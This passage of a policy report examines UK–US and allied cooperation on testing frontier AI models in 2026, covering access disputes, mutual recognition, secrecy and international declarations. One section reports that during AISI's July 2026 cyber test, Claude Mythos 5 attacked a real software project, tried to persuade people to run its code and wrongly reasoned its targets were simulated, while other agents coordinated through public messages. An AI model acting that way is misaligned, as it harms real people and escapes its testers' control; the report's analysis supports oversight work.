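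*The Telegraph* credited the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). The restored access also covered Google DeepMind, which Politico had not named as a recipient of the request. Either the request had gone to more companies than Politico knew, or *The Telegraph* was listing the developers that usually work with AISI. Britain does not seem to have softened its policy in return. The day after the report, Narayan was due to argue in a speech that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

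Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it was probably longer. For Mythos 5.1, it began no later than the model's release, around 1 September, so it lasted about 40 days if AISI got access as soon as *The Telegraph* published its story.

#### What officials confirmed

Most of this account depends on people who would not give their names. Both companies refused to discuss the request with reporters and the White House did not answer their questions, according to Stan. The main claims have quite different support:

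| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations at first | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| AISI lacked access to Anthropic's model | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, as Stan reports |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for a US review | Politico's unnamed sources. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. |
| The aim was to secure American systems first | One unnamed senior US official |
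| The request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 | Reporters' inference. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. |
| The White House dropped the request after British lobbying | *The Telegraph* |

Officials of both governments described the request, though anonymously, so it is fairly certain that it was made. Its link to Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Butcher writes that the White House ordered companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic released the model at the very start of September, so any request that influenced its decision must have come by then. The other accounts describe a request, not an order. A developer can legally refuse a request, though Anthropic had good reason to be careful after the export controls of June.

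### Whether AISI tested the models that followed

The best evidence that access returned is the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which has a section on testing by AISI. Anthropic released the models on 9 November, four weeks after the reported reversal, and Mowshowitz reviewed the card two days later. Developers normally publish the card with the model, so AISI almost certainly had access before the release. The section is in the card's chapter on alignment, which suggests that AISI examined how the models behave. Its placement doesn't show whether AISI also tested their hacking or biological skills.

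The evidence shows that AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, but not when. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for a model to break into. AISI designed its newer ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy has stronger defences than AISI's earlier range and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

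AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer can't do, so OpenAI must have cooperated. But the tests could have taken place before the release, after it or both. AISI expects to test other companies' models in future, but its published results on this range do not yet include Mythos 5.2, so outsiders can't compare the two companies' best models on AISI's most demanding cyber test.

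### What developers' consent is worth

The dispute showed that a developer willing to cooperate with AISI may still withhold a model because its own government asks it to. Before then, the obvious danger was that a developer would stop cooperating because testing was slow, expensive or embarrassing. If the US government asks a developer to withhold a model, AISI has nobody to appeal to. The developer has no obligation to AISI, and the 2024 memorandum does not require the White House even to warn the institute in advance.

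Developers' consent proved fairly resilient, and access seems to have returned within weeks without a new law or treaty. The companies had their own reasons to want this, because AISI finds flaws that they can fix before attackers exploit them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. But British ministers apparently had to lobby for access that AISI had previously arranged directly with the companies, and they may have to do so again for a later model.

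Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to put more effort into work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping to build a British industry of private testers and researching ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. This would make the institute less vulnerable to another request from Washington, but it would not replace testing before release, which lets a developer change the safeguards before anyone outside uses the model.

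The largest uncertainty is whether American agencies still go first. *The Telegraph* reported that developers may share models with AISI before release, but that could happen before, during or after a US review. If a developer has a model ready 40 days before its planned release, AISI would have all 40 days if it started alongside the Americans, but only ten if it had to wait for a 30-day American review. Both arrangements would count as access before release, but in ten days AISI would struggle to find a serious flaw, report it and check the developer's fix.

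Executive Order 14409 could produce the shorter period without any new request. If an allied government's testers count as "other trusted partners", AISI would get the models after the 30-day American period. The unnamed official's explanation, that American systems must be secure before partners get the models, fits that reading. The unpublished framework might settle the point.

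## What stands in the way of a UK–US agreement on testing standards

An agreement on testing standards could range from a shared glossary to a commitment by both governments to block the release of the same dangerous models. AISI and CAISI could manage the more modest versions largely by themselves. The more ambitious ones need laws that neither country has, and an American office with the authority to hold all the others to the agreement.

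### What an agreement could contain

The table runs from the least demanding element to the most demanding.

| Element | What the two countries would agree | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary and tools | To use the same terms and software | Partly in place |
| Shared methods | To run a given kind of test in the same way | Some joint research, but no common procedure |
| Joint tests | To examine the same model together and compare findings | Done several times, each time by choice |
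| Guaranteed access | To let each other's testers have new models | No guarantee |
| Mutual recognition | To accept each other's results in place of their own | None |
| Common thresholds for action | To respond in the same way to the same finding | None |

Tools are the easiest part of an agreement because Britain already gives away Inspect, AISI's testing program. Inspect divides a test into a set of tasks, a procedure by which the model attempts them, and a rule for scoring the answers. An American evaluator can therefore use secret tasks while keeping AISI's procedure and scoring rule. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard tool for public bodies, charities and companies if the British government keeps paying for it.

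Two testers can still report very different numbers using the same program. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt has a 30% chance of recording a success, while a tester who allows five and counts the attack as solved if any of them works has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). A shared method would specify the number of attempts, the computing budget, the tools available to the model and whether its safeguards are on.

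To guarantee access, each government could require its developers to supply models to the other's testers or, more weakly, promise not to obstruct them. Mutual recognition would go further by letting a test in one country replace a test in the other, but each government could still decide how to act on the result. Common thresholds would limit that freedom. For example, the two governments might agree that a model able to take over a well-defended company network without help should go only to vetted defenders for its first 60 days.

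### How mutual recognition works for medicines

Britain and the United States already have a treaty, the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, which covers telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) and the inspection of medicine factories. Its joint committee can coordinate talks on further subjects, so a framework for an AI annex exists.

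The treaty commits each country to accept the other's test results, but the tests measure compliance with the importing country's rules. Under Article 4, neither country accepts the other's standards. Each regulator can still ban or recall a product it considers unsafe, provided it tells the other side within 15 days.

The part on medicines grew out of an older American agreement with the EU, which was slow to take effect. The two sides signed it in 1998 but never fully implemented its section on medicines, according to *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator. In 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe audits that checked European regulators against 78 indicators. The FDA then assessed each country's regulator itself, reading its laws, sample inspection reports and training records. It finished the last assessment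 for human medicines in July 2019, 21 years after the signing. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, had supplied ten auditors to the audit programme, according to its *EU FDA mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017).

The FDA recognises only regulators that it considers "capable", which means they must have the legal authority to inspect factories against a standard, enough trained staff, rules on conflicts of interest and the power to protect the public from bad products. AISI has the staff, but it has no legal authority to inspect anything, no official standard to inspect against and no power to act on what it finds. CAISI would fail for the same reasons.

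Recognition also began with the least urgent inspections. FDA's *United Kingdom (UK) Mutual Recognition Agreement* limits it to routine factory checks and leaves out gene and cell therapies. The two sides were still considering whether to add vaccines. The FDA plans to use a partner's inspections in deciding whether to approve a new medicine only after each side has studied the other's programme thoroughly. A test of an unreleased AI model resembles an inspection done before approval much more than a routine visit, because it concerns one new product with a launch date. The EU has moved a little further. Since October 2025, its national regulators have been able to postpone their own inspection of a factory outside the United States if the FDA has already inspected it. They decide case by case, according to European Medicines Agency guidance (EMA, 2026).

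When two AI test results differ, it is easier to find out why than when two factory inspections do, because two institutes can run the same test on identical copies of a model. A factory changes from day to day, so the FDA expects two inspectors to notice different things. If the institutes had the legal powers, they could probably build confidence in each other faster than the medicines regulators did.

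### The American tests are secret

Executive Order 14409 classifies the NSA's process for measuring cyber capabilities. AISI can't adopt a method it isn't allowed to see, and the NSA can hardly accept a British result as equivalent without comparing the two tests. Secrecy therefore blocks shared methods, mutual recognition and common thresholds for the most dangerous cyber capabilities. It is much less of an obstacle to agreement on biology testing, where CAISI works in unclassified settings, or on shared tools and vocabulary.

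The White House text lets officials share their assessments with researchers but does not mention allied governments. Officials could perhaps treat AISI's staff as researchers, but an explicit arrangement would be safer.

The most direct remedy would be to show the tests to British officials with security clearance. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have exchanged secrets under a formal agreement since 1946, and the National Cyber Security Centre, which already advises AISI on its cyber tests, is part of GCHQ. But AISI publishes much of its work, and staff who had seen the American tests would have to be careful about what they wrote afterwards.

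The two countries could also compare their tests without exchanging questions. Suppose both agencies test the same ten existing models, and the NSA reveals only which three pass its threshold. If AISI's tests rank those three highest, the match is unlikely to be luck, because a random ranking would produce it once in 120 tries. AISI could then estimate whether a new model would pass the NSA's threshold. The NSA would have to agree to release the list, and the agencies would have to repeat the comparison whenever the NSA moved its threshold or models acquired a new kind of skill.

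### Different subjects

AISI tests for much more than hacking, which is the only subject of the American framework. If AISI found a biological danger, for example, the order would provide no threshold to compare the result with.

This rules out common thresholds outside cyber for now, but otherwise it is a fairly small obstacle. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, so the two institutes can share methods and run joint tests in those fields, as they did for biology in 2024. An agreement could therefore have one part on hacking that involved the NSA and another on biology between CAISI and AISI. A broader order or one of the bills in Congress would let the US government add thresholds later.

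### Too many offices in Washington

British officials can easily find an American partner for technical work but would have trouble finding one that can make a lasting commitment. CAISI signed the 2024 memorandum, but decisions about frontier models also involve the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce Department's export-control office and the Super Intelligence Force. In August, members of Congress attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

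Despite this confusion, CAISI can share tools and methods because it doesn't need other offices to do so, but it can't guarantee access to models. It could promise in good faith that AISI would get every new model, and another office could then ask the developers to wait. The FDA had no such problem with medicines, since it both carries out inspections and decides how to act on them.

An agreement signed by the White House would help more than another one between institutes. It could name one office to answer for the others. It could also copy a rule from the mutual recognition treaty, under which the United States and United Kingdom give each other 60 days' notice of relevant changes to their rules, or tell each other as soon as practicable if safety is at stake. Such a rule would have called for warning Britain about the September 2026 request to developers. The Force is due to finish its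 review on 12 February 2027, so British negotiators have a reason to make their case before then. A statute that put a single regulator in charge would be more durable, because a president can abolish a task force in a day.

### No law to enforce and no standard to recognise

AISI depends on developers' consent, which limits what Britain can offer in a negotiation. Britain can't guarantee the Americans access to a model from Google DeepMind in London, for example. It also can't offer to excuse American developers from a British test in return for an American one, because no developer has to take a British test.

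Under the mutual recognition treaty, each side accepts results that show compliance with "specified legislative, regulatory, and administrative provisions". Neither US federal law nor British law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet. California's SB 53 makes developers follow their own safety frameworks, but these differ between companies. Without a common standard, AISI might not know which requirements a model had met if CAISI certified that it had passed.

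These gaps block mutual recognition of the kind used for medicines. To fill them, Britain would need at least an access law, and the United States would need a law like the FRONTIER Act or the MONITOR Act. Both American bills would use private organisations to test or verify models. That would suit the treaty, which lets each country designate testing bodies whose results the other accepts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation service could certify private AI testers. An American regulator might eventually accept a British laboratory's reports if it tested against American rules.

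Common thresholds may be possible sooner, although they seem more demanding. Two governments do not need a statute to agree to respond to a finding in the same way, because they can make a joint request to the developer. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a request from one government. The developer could still legally refuse a joint request, and such a request would create the same problems of secrecy and unequal treatment in both countries that the American interventions of 2026 created in one.

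### Most of the developers are American

Under an agreement on AI testing, the United States would give up some control over when foreigners see a new model and get little access in return. The American government can deal directly with Anthropic, OpenAI and most of their rivals, while Britain needs those companies' models and has only one comparable developer based on its territory. The arrangement for medicines was more balanced, because the United States and Europe each had factories that the other wanted to inspect. Before mutual recognition of inspections began, the FDA and European regulators sometimes visited the same site in the same year, so both saved money by sharing reports.

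This is probably the biggest obstacle to guaranteed access, and more technical work won't remove it. Britain has to offer something other than models, and AISI's findings are its best offer because they also protect American customers. Britain could promise to report every serious flaw to American agencies within a day of confirming it, and not to disclose it publicly until the developer had fixed it.

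Britain could also ask for less, for example a promise that Washington would not delay AISI's access for more than ten days. The Americans could make that promise much more easily than a promise to deliver models, and it would fit the present system, in which AISI arranges access with each developer.

CAISI still couldn't legally pass a company's model or secrets to AISI unless the company agreed. Congress solved this problem for medicines in 2012, when it let the FDA share certain trade secrets with a foreign regulator without the company's written consent. The FDA must first certify that the foreign government can protect the information, and must get its written promise to do so. Congress could pass a similar rule for AI testing, or developers could consent in advance in their agreements with CAISI.

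The other problem is export control. The June 2026 order against Anthropic barred all foreign nationals from two models, which would have included AISI's staff. An agreement should therefore exempt allied government testers from any similar order. There is a precedent in AUKUS, the US security partnership with Australia and Britain, under which the State Department exempted much defence trade with both countries from licensing in 2024.

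### Trade, taxes and platform rules

The American government has other complaints about British technology policy and can use cooperation on AI as leverage. Since 2020 Britain has charged a 2% tax on revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Most of the companies that pay it are American. The Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom fine American platforms. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December his administration suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal over trade terms.

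British officials evidently take the risk seriously. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, diplomats tried to reassure the Trump administration that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). Britain would presumably have to offer similar reassurance about a law on access to models, since nearly every company it affected would be American.

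Trade disputes mostly threaten guaranteed access and any formal treaty, because ministers have to sign these. They matter less for shared methods and joint tests, which continued while the Tech Prosperity Deal was suspended. This is a reason to keep a testing agreement short, technical and separate from trade deals, so that there is little to bargain over.

It is also a reason to be wary of adding AI to the mutual recognition treaty. The treaty is meant to open markets, and a country that believes the other has shut out its products can eventually terminate an annex or the entire agreement. A quarrel about telephones or medicines could therefore put AI testing at risk. Putting testing into a large trade deal that neither side wanted to lose might protect it better in the long run, but the fate of the Tech Prosperity Deal makes that look unwise for now.

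### The AISI test of July 2026

Even a friendly American government would want to know whether a foreign agency could safely handle a powerful model with its safeguards turned off. AISI's cyber tests in July 2026 raised this question.

The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and they had internet access, as was AISI's standard practice at the time. In 9 of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Other models did so in only one of their 79 runs.

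Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, and it also contacted other people and tried to persuade them to run its code. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and that other agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after it noticed the problem. It acknowledged that it had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and that nobody was monitoring the runs live. The tasks were also close to impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods. AISI concluded that testers should assume from the start that a capable model may exceed its instructions.

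Anthropic placed some of the blame on its model. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses the British incident together with three break-ins that Anthropic's models carried out after an outside evaluator's test environment was set up incorrectly. It attributes them to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. The two accounts are compatible, because a better-sealed test would have contained Mythos 5 even though the model's behaviour made containment more necessary. In its later investigation, AISI (2026) also treats the model's behaviour as a contributing cause, but insists that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

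That investigation bears directly on common standards. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

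Testers need a rule for cases where a model carries out an attack but seems to think it is in a simulation. Without one, one institute might disregard the attack while another counted the same attack as serious misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of a fault whether or not the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. AISI and CAISI could adopt that rule now as part of a shared method.

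The incident is an obstacle to guaranteed access and to joint cyber tests, especially for models without safeguards. A common security standard for test environments would do much to remove this obstacle. The standard could require live monitoring, written reasons for any internet connection and a report to the other government within a day of a serious incident. Each institute could inspect the other's test environment, much as medicines regulators watched each other's audits. The standard should also cover private testers and developers, since the three other break-ins did not involve AISI.

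### What favours an agreement

Britain and the United States already trust each other with secrets more dangerous than AI test questions. In September 2026 they also announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems between teams in their defence ministries, partly to protect critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partnership should create demand for common testing methods, because military systems from two countries can't safely work together unless each side trusts the other's tests. The governments have not published a timetable, a budget or a list of projects.

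These ties will help most with classified tests, but they are much weaker protection against a political decision. The news that the White House had asked developers to withhold models from AISI came only days after the partnership was announced.

AISI's expertise gives Washington a practical reason to cooperate. Stan notes that Bloomberg called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Nuclear history offers an encouraging parallel. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from American atomic research, although British scientists had helped to build the first bombs. It changed the law in 1958, the year after Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb. Congress had other reasons, including the shock of the first Soviet satellite, but Britain's progress had given it something to trade. AISI's position is weaker in one respect, because it needs access to American models to maintain its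 expertise.

Developers also have a reason to want an agreement. Each government test takes up engineers' time before a launch and creates another opportunity for a leak. A single set of tests accepted by both countries would reduce these burdens. This incentive is modest while testing is voluntary, because a developer can decline a duplicate test that is too much trouble. It would grow quickly if both countries passed laws requiring testing.

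Duplicate tests also have some value. Suppose each institute has an independent 50% chance of finding a certain flaw. Together they have a 75% chance, so accepting one institute's result in place of a second test would let more flaws through. The loss is smaller if both use the same methods, because they then tend to miss the same flaws. While methods are this unreliable, the two countries would do better to share full results and keep the right to run their own tests, as the medicines regulators do.

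Britain and the United States could reach such an agreement without new laws. CAISI and AISI could publish common methods for biology tests and unclassified cyber tests, adopt one security standard, and exchange their findings on every model that both have tested. The White House could also limit how long it asks developers to keep a model from AISI, and promise to warn Britain before making such a request. It has already dropped one request, which Reuters took as a sign of a softer stance on international safety work, according to The Straits Times. Britain would have to accept that the promise was not legally binding and that the next administration could withdraw it.

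## What other allied governments can do to align requirements

An agreement between Britain and the United States would leave out most of the countries where people use frontier models. Other allies can align their requirements by developing common tests, setting conditions for selling models in their markets, and signing political declarations. They have made the most progress on common tests, which commit them to less than the other two approaches do.

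### The network of AI institutes

In November 2024 ten governments and institutions set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States hosted the network's launch in San Francisco and was its first chair.

After talks in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and the network's new name probably made membership easier to defend in Washington. The same ten members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference (UK AISI).

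The network has run three joint exercises whose findings are public.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | The American, British and Singaporean institutes | Singapore | Singapore (data leaks and fraud) and Britain (hacking) |
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | A mix of open and closed models |
| Tasks | Academic knowledge, answers that go beyond a supplied text, and use of several languages | More than 6,000 prompts in ten languages about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Jobs for AI agents, taken from public tests |
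| Main result | Small differences in method affected the scores | Safeguards held up better in some languages than in others | Lessons about how to test agents, with little emphasis on scores |

The first exercise is the most relevant to common requirements, because it showed that competent testers can get different results from the same model. Some of the variation came from optimisation techniques that reduce the computing power a model needs, such as storing its weights less precisely. Suppose two countries require a model to refuse at least 95% of dangerous requests. If one tests a full copy that refuses 96% and the other tests a compressed copy that refuses 94%, they will reach opposite decisions about the same model.

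The second exercise covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Both human reviewers and an AI model graded the answers, and the AI grader was less reliable in some languages than in others. Small institutes can make a useful contribution to multilingual testing. An attacker in London can type a request in Telugu, so a weakness that only a Telugu speaker would notice is a danger in other countries too.

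The United States is still a member of the network but is not listed as a participant in the second and third exercises. It has stayed involved in the work on methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which are tests that a computer runs and scores. Britain planned to publish its best practice for evaluating models at the network's July 2026 meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

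None of the three exercises tested an unreleased frontier model, so although the network can help its members use the same testing methods, it hasn't given them any new models to test.

### European rules outside Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to American developers as soon as they sell a model in Europe. Companies often then follow European rules everywhere because this is cheaper than making a separate European product, a pattern the law professor Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect."

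Testing fits this pattern fairly well. A developer trains one set of weights, and a model that can help design a virus in one country can do so in any other. Tests run for the EU therefore also apply to the model released elsewhere. Developers can vary release dates by country much more easily than the model itself. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from European users, and Apple delayed some AI features in Europe. European law may therefore improve testing for other countries but delay products in Europe.

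Other countries could also use the documents developers write for the EU. Canada, for instance, could require a safety report on each frontier model and accept the one the developer already wrote under the EU's Code of Practice. The developer would do little extra work, and Canadian officials could still judge the evidence for themselves.

Getting the same report from the European Commission would be harder, because Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep developers' information confidential. The Commission can share that information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that protects its confidentiality. Britain's AISI is not a regulator, so it may not be eligible to receive it. The simplest solution is for the developer to send one report to several governments.

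Accepting European test results would achieve less than it seems to. The EU AI Act lets developers choose their own tests, so a country that relied on the results would mostly be relying on the developers.

#### Washington's objections

The American government has criticised foreign rules without stopping its companies from following them. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a White House official said the country would ask the G20 not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada indicated that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

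Stan considers the American position effective because it is about procedure, so Washington can oppose a new body without debating any particular rule. But this opposition comes too late to affect the EU AI Office, which already exists. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of other leaders, including China's Xi Jinping.

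Most leading American developers have nevertheless signed the EU's Code, perhaps because they want European customers even if they agree with the White House about European regulation.

### Technical standards

Governments can also agree on tests through the bodies that write industrial standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI. It sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a company could be certified and still release a dangerous model.

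National standards bodies, including China's, vote on each draft. A draft normally passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so neither the United States nor its allies have a veto.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act. These standards carry more legal weight, because a company that follows one recognised by the Commission is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The British Standards Institution remained a full member of both bodies after Brexit, so British experts help to write standards for a law that Britain has not adopted. Their committee has concentrated on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and has fallen behind schedule, and companies still rely on the Code for frontier models.

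Allies could avoid duplicating work on standards, since existing agreements let the European bodies adopt international ones. The United States is contributing too. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists a task group for a "zero draft" on testing and evaluation, an early text that NIST offers to standards bodies as a starting point. American officials who reject new institutions are evidently still willing to work through existing standards bodies, so standards are more likely to include the United States than a new treaty would be.

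The Common Criteria, an ISO/IEC standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards, is an encouraging precedent. About 30 countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, accept one another's certificates under it, though only up to a modest level of scrutiny.

The main problem with an international standard is that it often takes about three years to develop, and tests written for today's models would be useless by then. A standard could instead cover things that change slowly, such as how testers report the number of attempts, the computing budget and the exact version of the model they used. The network of institutes could update the test questions separately.

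### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both lists also include companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but only the first includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

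*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Germany, South Korea, Australia and the EU itself are also missing from both lists.

The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and set up a public collection of material such as testing protocols. They also intend to classify incidents the same way and warn each other about serious ones. Developers promise to keep mechanisms for shutting down models that they control, including during training and internal use.

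The commitment on outside testing is much weaker. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI could keep that promise by doing what it did before, and no government gains a right to see a model. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The published texts also differ slightly. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

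The plan for reporting incidents is probably the most useful part. The EU's Code and New York's law define an incident differently and set different reporting deadlines. If governments agreed on the definitions and used one form, developers would save time during an emergency and officials could compare cases. Governments could do this without first settling the argument about licensing.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

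Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 after the Miami summit in December 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
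- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit. Leaders will then have almost a year to negotiate before the British summit on 27 and 28 November 2027 (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026). Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

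The third guardrail matters most for testing. In a parliamentary hearing transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggested that the experts might be embedded in the laboratories. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its use of AI for safety work. Independent experts are much less useful to other governments if the developer can edit what they publish, so the compact would need a rule on such editing.

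#### AISI's letter of 29 November

Burnham's plan drew on a letter from AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". In further passages quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the directors say there are no known methods for making a model consistently act as its developers intend, and find no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems.

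This is a serious warning about the standards' limits because it comes from an institute that would help write them. A common test can show that two models were examined in the same way, but it can't certify that either is safe. The letter also raises a question of timing. If a company uses a model to build its successor, some of the danger comes before any outside customer has access, and a compact limited to testing before public release would miss it.

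#### Whether the G20 can agree

Burnham hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did in 2009, when Britain last led the G20 and used it to strengthen financial regulation after the banking crisis, according to a Politico analysis retold in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). The 2009 summit created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards and reviews how countries apply them but cannot bind governments. A similar body could work for AI testing. But in 2009 the United States had just been through the crisis and wanted an agreement, whereas it now opposes new institutions.

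Britain could avoid part of this objection by using the existing network of institutes instead of creating a new body. Burnham also seems to be choosing his words with Washington in mind. He told the committee that "guardrails" was President Trump's phrase.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. That is right for an agreement to prevent a global loss of control, since Chinese developers also build very capable models, but it makes cooperation on tests harder. AISI would not want to share its best methods for measuring models' hacking skills with Beijing, so a compact that included China would probably have to leave those methods out. Britain may need a broad agreement on principles and incidents, and a separate one with close allies on testing.

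The United Nations has the widest membership but is probably the slowest route to aligned requirements. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for global rules on AI, and the UN could involve countries that have no testing institute and no seat in the G20. But the American government has rejected centralised international control of AI, and few governments would let a UN body examine models they consider important to national security.

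### What individual allies can contribute

Canada has the closest arrangement with Britain. The two governments renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after news emerged that AISI had regained early access to American models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises work on interoperable standards and regular exchanges about evaluation methods, but the two countries have so far agreed only to "explore" coordinated evaluations. They can send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand, which gives American officials a trusted way to receive allied findings even when trade talks are going badly.

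**Japan** has had a safety institute since February 2024. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it started the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a reporting form in 2025, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have completed it. Companies use the form to describe their practices, not to report test results, but their participation shows that developers will fill in one questionnaire for many governments.

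**France** formed its institute in 2025 by linking existing bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and a national computing research centre. It can also offer its partners a domestic developer, Mistral, which has signed the Paris Call, although its models trail the leading American ones.

**Germany** has a new institute, but only the EU represents the country in the international network. Germany's federal cybersecurity office has long certified products under the Common Criteria, and that experience would help turn research methods into procedures that many laboratories can follow. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, named Germany, France and Canada as "middle powers" with which Britain would work.

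Allied governments could divide the testing and share their results. Britain might lead on testing for hacking ability, for example, while Japan and France lead on testing safeguards in their own languages. This would also suit developers, because five governments that each wanted ten days alone with a model would take 50 days in total.

### Whether allies would get more access together

Most allies start from a worse position than Britain. In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Manthorpe writes in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the American order that took Fable 5 offline that same month caused a major panic among thinkers on AI outside the United States.

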